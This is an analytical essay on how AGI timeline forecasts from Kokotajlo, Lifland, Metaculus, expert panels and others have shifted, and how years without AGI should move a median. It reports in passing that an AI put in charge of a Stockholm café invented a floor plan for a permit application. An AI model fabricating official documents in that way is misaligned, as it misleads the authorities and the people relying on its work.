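Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have published their changing views in unusual detail. By AGI they mean an AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Unlike Davidson's definition, theirs sets no limit on cost. In the table below, the medians up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The April figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

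| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median wait never changes, so each year without AGI moves the median date one year later. Under a Lomax distribution with $\alpha = 1$, each year without AGI moves it two years later. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later during 2025, so under either model, at least a year and a half of that shift needs an explanation other than elapsed time.

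In his own explanations, he cites evidence and arguments. In February 2025 he pointed to an argument about how much work would remain after AI systems had mastered existing benchmarks, and said that a slowdown in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had probably influenced his intuitions. By November he thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published in April.

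Lifland's forecast also changed because of his group's modeling. In July 2025 he moved his median later by two years, partly because the group had corrected errors in its forecasting model, and in November he moved it again after seeing intermediate results from a new model. Finding a mistake in a model is a good reason to change a forecast, but it is separate from both non-arrival and evidence of progress. A reader who saw only the forecast dates might mistake such a change for a response to news about AI.

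The April 2026 revision relied much more on capability results. After adding newer models to METR's data, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Both had forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

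In its August 2026 update, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as technically feasible, so a government slowdown would not count as evidence against these forecasts. The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. This comparison is a practical way to estimate the progress factor because the group described a fast path before seeing the results.

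The same update estimates the arrival of an Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The three estimates are close together, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But they are not fully independent, because each feeds into the same model, with its projections of computing power and research progress, and better coding systems raise all three measures. If the results on three such measures each seem twice as likely under the fast-arrival hypothesis, it would therefore be wrong to multiply the odds by eight.

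### Forecasts without stated reasons

The two factors are harder to separate in crowd forecasts because each forecaster may have different reasons. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would be able to pass a Turing test, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old Atari game. A related question covers a "general" system, which must also pass a longer and more adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car. Neither definition requires a system to be able to do virtually every cognitive task.

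Between the end of August and the end of October 2025, the Metaculus median for the weakly general system moved back six months, from April 2027 to October 2027. Two months without arrival would have moved it back two months under a constant yearly chance and four under the Lomax distribution, so either the forecasters must have changed their minds about something or different people must have joined them.

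The August forecast also gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026. Suppose that date passed without the system arriving and nobody learned anything else. Removing that 25% and rescaling the rest would move the median to the old forecast's 62.5% point, roughly halfway between its April 2027 median and its June 2030 upper quartile. Elapsed time alone would therefore have moved the median to some time in 2028.

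Metaculus forecasts have varied widely during 2026. One reading gives September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, while the figures in late July were August 2028 and October 2032. Both dates for the general system are earlier than the median in October 2025, which was June 2033, even though the passage of time without AGI would by itself have moved that median later. Evidence of progress is the obvious explanation, but the published medians can't confirm it.

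Other forecasters changed direction at about the same time. FutureSearch (2026) found that in 2025 only one of the people it follows, Benjamin Todd, moved his forecast to an earlier date, whereas everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did so. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were reacting to the same few models and read each other's forecasts.

### What people saw in 2026

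Whether a result should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. Wiblin (2026) applied this principle to the year's evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Useful AI agents had arrived about a year sooner than he might have guessed, and AI companies' revenue had grown faster. He was impressed that METR's time horizons were doubling every four months, but this continued an existing trend, so he did not count it as a reason to shorten his forecast. Overall, he moved his AGI forecast about one year earlier.

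A result that a forecaster expected can still favour one hypothesis over another. Suppose someone puts 20% on fast arrival and 80% on slow, and thinks continued four-month doubling has a 90% chance under fast and a 60% chance under slow. They give it a 66% chance overall, so they expect it to happen. But it is 1.5 times as likely under fast as under slow, which more than offsets the factor of 0.79 from a year without AGI.

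METR's measure has several limitations. The tasks are well-specified work in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, where automatic feedback makes training easiest. The professionals in the human comparison are new to the code, and Wiblin suggests that someone familiar with it could finish much faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time in some cases. Success half the time is also a low standard for replacing staff. As a rule of thumb, METR says that a model always succeeds at a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest.

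The best models are also now too capable for the test to measure precisely. They often complete tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR doesn't have enough longer tasks. As a result, forecasters can't use the test to tell steady progress from rapid acceleration, the distinction they most need to make.

AI's share of AI research is a more direct measure, because a system that could do all of it would be close to AGI or could help to build it. Anthropic reports that its AI system, Claude, writes 80% of the code the company adds to its products and systems, and that each employee ships eight times as much code as eighteen months earlier. Wiblin points out that coding is only one part of the research, and that it takes up less of people's time as AI does more of it. Anthropic also tested its Mythos model's research judgement. In cases picked because the human researchers thought they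 had taken a wrong direction, the model proposed a better one 64% of the time, compared with 20% in cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well. AI systems judged both sets of proposals.

Mythos also shows the danger of updating on a single release. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, it delivered roughly six months of progress in three months. If that pace had continued, AGI would have arrived in half the time. But the rate returned to normal over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research. Wiblin explains the jump as a one-off gain from training an unusually large model earlier than the trend would have predicted.

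AI systems did much worse at running a business. Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook. Over two months, the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. In 2026, Wiblin counts this kind of weakness as his main reason to expect AGI later, though he also sees systems getting better at such work.

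### If slow predicts the same benchmarks

A sceptic can accept all the programming results and still deny that they favour the fast component. Suppose AGI is hard because it needs long-term planning, original insight or learning from very little experience, and current training methods barely improve these. Programming systems would still improve quickly, because programs are easy to check and developers earn a lot of money from them. If the year's benchmark gains were only 1.1 times as likely under fast as under slow, the gains and the year without AGI would together multiply the odds of fast by 0.87. The sceptic should then expect AGI somewhat later, even though the same results led an enthusiast to expect it sooner.

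Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives some support for this view. It notes that people can expect AGI late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AGI is. This is an important difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. In the survey Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 or earlier predicted the year's progress about as accurately as the others did. Results that both camps predict can't show which camp is right about AGI.

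This defence is less convincing if sceptics adopt it only after seeing the results. In late 2025, many people in the industry thought AI agents would need a major advance, such as the ability to keep learning from experience, before they could do significant jobs. A few months later, programmers were handing agents substantial projects, although, as far as Wiblin could see, nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles. Anyone whose slow hypothesis had ruled this out should give that hypothesis less weight. They could still hold a different slow hypothesis, in which the missing abilities matter for running a café or directing research but not for writing software.

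To separate that hypothesis from fast arrival, forecasters need evidence on which the two disagree. Fast arrival becomes more likely if training on programming also improves performance in work that is hard to check, while slow arrival becomes more likely if the gap between performance in programming and in that work keeps widening. Wiblin reports that no existing test can measure whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because the two kinds of work are too different to put on one scale. In the meantime, reasonable people can disagree about how large the progress factor is, and even whether it outweighs another year without AGI.

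### What Davidson's exclusion protects, and what it costs

Davidson deliberately left out all this evidence because he wanted only a starting probability. Leaving it out keeps short-term changes in opinion from affecting the forecast. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, he compared them to a powerful alien tool. Wiblin had nearly finished a video on why AGI forecasts were moving later when they began moving earlier again. If Davidson had fitted his prior to such impressions, it would have been just as unstable, and nobody could have told how much of the answer came from the history of research and how much from the latest model.

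It also prevents the less obvious error of deciding how likely a result was under each component after seeing it. Written predictions can help. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses forecasts for the year that its author recorded in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for time horizons already looked clearly too cautious. The prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was harder to score, because it seemed to have failed but turned out to be more ambiguous on a second look.

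A forecaster can update Davidson's prior on evidence of progress, but the result depends heavily on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the forecaster starts from Davidson's 4.6% probability of AGI by 2036, which already accounts for AGI not arriving by 2025, and then finds four signs of progress, each twice as likely if AGI comes by 2036 as if it doesn't. If the signs are independent, they raise the estimate to 44%. If all four reflect the same improvement in programming and count as only one, they raise it to 9%. The prior may also already include part of the progress. Someone who counts trials in compute has allowed for larger training runs, so benchmark gains that follow predictably from those runs are weaker evidence for them than for someone who counts calendar years.

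Without any such adjustment, the prior is of little use for the next few years, because it gives the same forecast for 2028 whether the AI systems of 2026 struggle with an hour's work or complete a day's work. That forecast could be too high or too low. Davidson acknowledges that someone who could measure how far away AGI is, and how fast progress towards it is, might have good reason to give a much lower probability than his prior does.

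Near-term forecasts need evidence of current progress. Anthropic, for example, predicted that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected this prediction to be proved clearly wrong by the middle of 2027. He thought that by early 2027 AI might double the speed of research engineering at the leading companies and usually complete tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day, which is much less than Anthropic was predicting. Choosing between the two forecasts before the deadline requires looking at what current systems can do and how quickly they are improving. Current systems matter much less for a forecast to 2100, because their performance on a day's programming is weak evidence about obstacles that researchers may not meet for decades.

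## What the mixture implies for published AGI forecasts

AGI forecasters usually publish a date, or a probability of arrival by some date. To compare these forecasts with a mixture, a reader has to convert them into yearly chances. Suppose someone gives a probability of $F_1$ to arrival by one date and $F_2$ to arrival by another date $n$ years later. The average yearly chance between the two dates is

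$$h = 1 - \left(\frac{1-F_2}{1-F_1}\right)^{1/n}$$

The fraction is the probability that AGI does not arrive in those $n$ years, given that it has not arrived by the first date. Taking the $n$th root spreads that probability evenly over the years. The result is roughly the yearly chance the forecaster would give during that period if AGI had not arrived and they had learned nothing else.

For Davidson's central estimates, the yearly chance falls from about 0.5% before 2036 to 0.2% afterwards.

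An expert panel surveyed in April and May 2026 gave much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together these imply a 40% chance by 2050. They also imply a nearly constant yearly chance, about 2.1% from the end of 2026 until 2050 and 2.2% for the rest of the century. Using the experts' quartiles as well, 2039 and 2065, gives a yearly chance that rises from 1.7% to 2.7% and then falls to 2.0%.

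Even if the yearly chance of AGI were flat, the experts could still be unsure how hard AGI is. Expected progress could happen to offset the downward update from each year without AGI.

Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, made a steeply rising forecast in *Automating AI Research*. He gave a 30% chance for 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, that an AI system could train its own successor without human involvement. This is not the same as AGI, though it might lead to AGI quickly. He did not expect it in 2026, so his yearly chance for 2027 is 30%. If 2027 passes without it, his chance for 2028 is (60 − 30) / (100 − 30), or about 43%.

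Clark adds that failure by the end of 2028 would reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods that people would need new ideas to fix. His forecast therefore resembles a desk with two drawers, each with a 30% chance of holding a letter, and a 40% chance that the letter is elsewhere. If the first drawer is empty, the chance of finding the letter in the second rises to 43%, then drops if that one is empty too. He gives no figure for 2029, but if people had a 5% chance of finding the new ideas each year, his yearly chance would fall from 43% in 2028 to 5% in 2029.

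By October he had moved his forecast earlier. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) quotes him as now thinking 2027 more likely than 2028, but gives no new percentages. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) notes that the test he cited measured how well models plan experiments and interpret results, and did not check whether they could build a successor. Even with the earlier forecast, the chance he gives each year, assuming no success before it, could still rise from 2027 to 2028. If he now gave 40% to 2027 and 25% to 2028, the chance for 2028 after no success in 2027 would be 25/60, or 42%.

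A median alone can't show whether the yearly chance is rising or falling, which is one reason to publish at least two points on the distribution. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends this, and summarises a survey of AI researchers as a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's distributions by US presidential term. The distribution gives AI that matches top human experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

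| Forecast | What has to arrive | Implied yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AGI at human cost | 0.5% to 2036, 0.2% to 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Automation of all tasks or occupations | 0.9% to 2048, 2.5% to 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel agreement that AGI exists | 1.7% to 2039, 2.6% to 2050, 2.7% to 2065, 2.0% to 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 11% this term, 15% next term, 10% the term after |
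| Clark, May 2026 | AI that trains its own successor | 30% in 2027, 43% in 2028 |

### Definitions, medians and late arrivals

The figures in the table differ by a factor of more than a hundred, but some of that difference comes from the middle column. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a later AI Impacts survey, carried out in December 2024, that shows how much wording matters. Researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines were 50% likely to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 as the date for the automation of every occupation. If the yearly chance is constant, those dates imply 3.8% and 0.9% a year. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the later date is hard to make sense of. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

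The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a more precise definition, under which an AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. Davidson's definition is stricter. It requires programs to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no more than the human cost. The panel's date is also when more than half of its members agree that a system meets their definition, which could be some time after developers built it.

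The 40% chance by 2050 also combines the experts' median answers to two questions, 80% and 2050, which may have come from different people. It is a reasonable summary, but possibly no member of the panel holds that view.

Averaging the panel's probabilities would avoid this, but the average is itself a mixture. Suppose half the members put the chance of AGI at a constant 1% a year and half put it at a constant 5%. Their average forecast starts at 3% a year and falls to 2.2% after twenty years without AGI, because the average then gives more weight to the members who expected a long wait. A reader could mistake this decline for a shared belief that progress will slow, even though every member expects the yearly chance to stay the same.

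The panel's 20% for "not before 2100" includes arrival after 2100 as well as no arrival at all, so it should not be used directly as the mixture's weight on the never-arrives hypothesis. If the yearly chance of arrival stayed at 2% after 2100, AGI would arrive by 2135 in about half of the cases that make up that 20%.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small survey that did ask separately about AGI never arriving. Of 103 researchers, 3.9% thought AGI could not be built and 22.3% thought it already existed. These figures are shares of people, so they can't serve as the mixture's weights either. A researcher who expects AGI in ten years may still think there is a 10% chance it never arrives. The answers of people who think AGI already exists also provide no yearly chance of future arrival.

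The year named in a forecast may be its median or its most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time his group published its scenario, but the group kept 2027 in the title partly because he still considered it the most likely year. Ord notes that Kokotajlo's later distribution peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

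"By 2028" is also ambiguous. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. The new figure works out to a yearly chance of about 40% if he means the end of 2028, and above 60% if he means the start.

### From the end of 2026

Suppose that, at the end of 2026, a forecaster puts 50% on a fast component with a rate of 25% a year, 40% on a slow one with a rate of 2% a year, and 10% on AGI never arriving. These weights are invented, and they already reflect the seventy years without AGI since 1956. The resulting median date is 2035, between Kokotajlo's and the expert panel's.

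The table shows what happens if the following years bring neither AGI nor other evidence that favours one component over another.

| Quiet years | Fast | Slow | Never | Yearly chance | Chance in next ten years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 53% | 2035 |
| 1 | 44% | 44% | 11% | 12% | 49% | 2038 |
| 2 | 39% | 49% | 13% | 11% | 44% | 2043 |
| 4 | 28% | 57% | 15% | 8.2% | 36% | 2055 |
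| 10 | 9% | 70% | 21% | 3.6% | 21% | 2081 |

The median moves twenty years later in the first four years. To see how fast a median should move, let $m$ be the median date for a forecaster who has reached time $s$ without AGI. Half of the probability that remains at $s$ must be used up by $m$, so $S(m) = S(s)/2$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{dm}{ds} = \frac{h(s)}{h(m)}$$

As years pass without AGI, the median date recedes at a rate equal to the yearly chance now divided by the yearly chance at the median date. At the end of 2026 this forecaster's yearly chance is 13.3%, and by the median date in 2035 it would have fallen to 4.4%, so the median starts by receding three years per year. After four years without AGI, the median recedes nearly six years per year, because it now falls in a period when almost nothing is left of the fast component. If a forecaster's yearly chance were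 rising instead, the median would recede by less than a year per year.

After about 69 quiet years the weight on never reaches 50%, and the median disappears.

### Why a receding date need not show bias

The forecaster can calculate in 2026 that four years without AGI would move the median to 2055. As with the falling yearly chance in the 1956 example, this is no reason to adopt 2055 now, because the current forecast already averages over the possibilities that AGI does and does not arrive in those four years.

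At the end of 2026, the forecaster's probability of AGI by the end of 2035 is 51%. There is a 35% chance that AGI arrives within four years, which would raise this probability to 100%, and a 65% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 25%. The average of 100% and 25%, weighted by those chances, is still 51%.

The possible changes in the median date don't average out to zero. If AGI arrives within the four years, it arrives on average nearly seven years before the 2035 median. If it doesn't, which is more likely, the median moves later by twenty years. The forecaster should therefore expect the date to move later by about eleven years on average. This is normal for a forecast with a long tail, although it would be a mistake to expect the probability of a fixed event to change on average.

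In an essay about the risk of catastrophe from AI, Carlsmith argues that people can predict the direction in which their opinions will move, contrary to a common view. People should generally expect to move towards the truth as evidence comes in, so someone who thinks an event unlikely should expect to become more confident that it won't happen. But the chance that someone's probability for an event will later double can't be more than 50%, and the chance that it will rise tenfold can't be more than 10%.

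The forecaster in the example reaches this limit exactly. Four years without AGI raise the forecaster's probability of no AGI by the end of 2035 from 49% to 75%, a factor of 1.53. The chance of a rise at least this large can't exceed 1/1.53, or 65%, which is also the chance of four years without AGI.

### What bias would look like

One sign of bias is a long run of years without AGI that the forecaster's own figures made improbable. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance every year for ten years, and sees none, had given that outcome less than a 6% chance. They may have been unlucky, but if they still say 25%, they are treating a guess about difficulty as a known rate. The forecaster with the 50/40/10 weights started at 13% and gave ten years without AGI a 47% chance, so the same record would be little evidence of bias in their forecast.

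A forecast can also show bias by changing in ways the forecaster could have predicted without new evidence. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen debates Abram Demski, who admits that his forecast has depended heavily on whom he talked to last. His median for superintelligence was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after talking to Kokotajlo. If he already knows both sets of arguments and can guess how his next conversation will change his forecast, he should make part of that change now. Other people's forecasts probably depend on their company as well.

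A series of revisions in one direction is harder to judge. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he suggested about 2030 or sooner, and he has since said 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). If he expects to keep moving his forecast earlier, he should move it further now. But two revisions in the same direction could easily be chance. Hassabis has also acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments take AI more seriously, so his public dates may not be pure forecasts.

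The AI Impacts surveys provide a longer record. Their 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, as Portfolio reports. If the yearly chance of arrival were constant and researchers had no other evidence, the date would have moved eight years later over this period. Instead it moved nineteen years earlier, which suggests that researchers as a group underestimated progress. However, most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, so it could reflect one large surprise. The surveys may also have reached different people.

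In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts have since made a similar error. In the spring, their median forecast for METR's 80%-reliability time horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

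These are errors about capabilities, and someone could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about AGI. The errors also all come from the same short period, so if a hundred forecasters missed the same surprise, their errors are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence. But if a group keeps underestimating progress, its members should adjust their forecasts without waiting for each new result.

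Revisions in both directions are more reassuring. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the group's modelled date for fully automated coding three to five years later, and a few months afterwards the group moved its forecasts earlier again. Neither change was obviously predictable from the one before. Large swings that keep cancelling out would still be a fault, because they would mean the forecaster had overreacted each time.

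### Broad, short and very late

Ord thinks most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world, and someone with a narrow forecast has to assume that few of the others understand the question better. Many experts also give broad forecasts. Even Kokotajlo, who is known for early dates, gives an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050.

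Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median arrival date is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred and about a one in five chance within five years. These figures imply a yearly chance of roughly 4% for the first five years, 6% or 7% from then until 2038, and under 2% after that.

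Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid a narrow forecast, but it doesn't determine how much weight each expert deserves. If some have repeatedly expected too little progress, as Todd found, an average that weights them all equally will be too late. A broad forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's, for example, gives a little over a 50% chance of ten years without AGI from the end of 2026.

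After those ten years, Ord could keep his general argument, but his median would move much later, to about 2070 if the yearly chance is constant between the points he gives, or somewhat earlier if it declines more gradually after 2038. He would also have to concede that the period he had thought most likely to bring transformative AI was nearly over, and he should give less weight in his average to the experts who had expected AGI by 2030.

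In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski defends a much narrower view. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that a general intelligence that rapidly improves itself will exist by 2029. He accepts that language models perform poorly on novel problems and need far more data than people do. But developers have already changed their methods twice in a few years, first by training models on human feedback and then on problems with checkable answers, and he expects more such changes. Researchers can try again when an approach fails, and they don't need to fix every weakness themselves if they can build systems good enough at AI research to take over the job.

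Benson-Tilsen asks what justifies extrapolating from a growing list of tasks AI can do to the ability to originate ideas. Evolution found the methods behind human intelligence through an enormous search, and he thinks people have discovered few comparable ones. He therefore sees success at tasks that resemble existing human work as weak evidence about how many of these methods are still missing. Years without AGI can't alone quickly settle this dispute over whether progress on known tasks favours the fast component.

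Ten years without AGI would settle much of this disagreement. Demski gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2029, so a miss would not by itself discredit his forecast. But he would have to concede that a decade of retries, with more money and better tools, had not been enough. In the 50/40/10 example, the probability of the fast component falls to 9% over the same period. Supporters of short timelines could answer that a slowdown in compute had reduced the number of real attempts. That answer would be fair from those who had predicted the slowdown, but others could be using it to excuse a failed forecast.

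At the other extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), estimate a probability of 0.4%. They require AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so neither very expensive superhuman AGI nor cheap AI with serious gaps would qualify. They divide the path to such AI into software, hardware and political steps, estimate the chance of each by 2043 assuming the earlier ones succeed, and multiply these estimates, which range from 16% to 95%. Spread evenly over the years to 2043, the 0.4% is a yearly chance of about one in 5,000.

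Multiplying probabilities makes the result very sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Ten steps at 60% each give a combined chance of 0.6%, while ten at 80% give 11%. The conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. If researchers have solved the software problems by 2043, progress has probably been fast and AI systems may be helping with the hardware, so each later step should look much easier than it does today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do condition on earlier success, but people find it difficult to imagine such a world fully enough to adjust every figure. Any step that can be bypassed should also be left out of the product.

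Ten years without AGI would give almost no reason to revise a forecast of a 0.4% chance of AGI by 2043, since that forecast made such a decade nearly certain. The decade would be about twelve times as likely on that forecast as on a fast component with a rate of 25% a year. But it would be very weak evidence against more moderate views. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance by 2043 would also have expected ten years without it, with a probability of about 94%, so the record would favour the 0.4% forecast over the 10% one by a factor of only 1.06.
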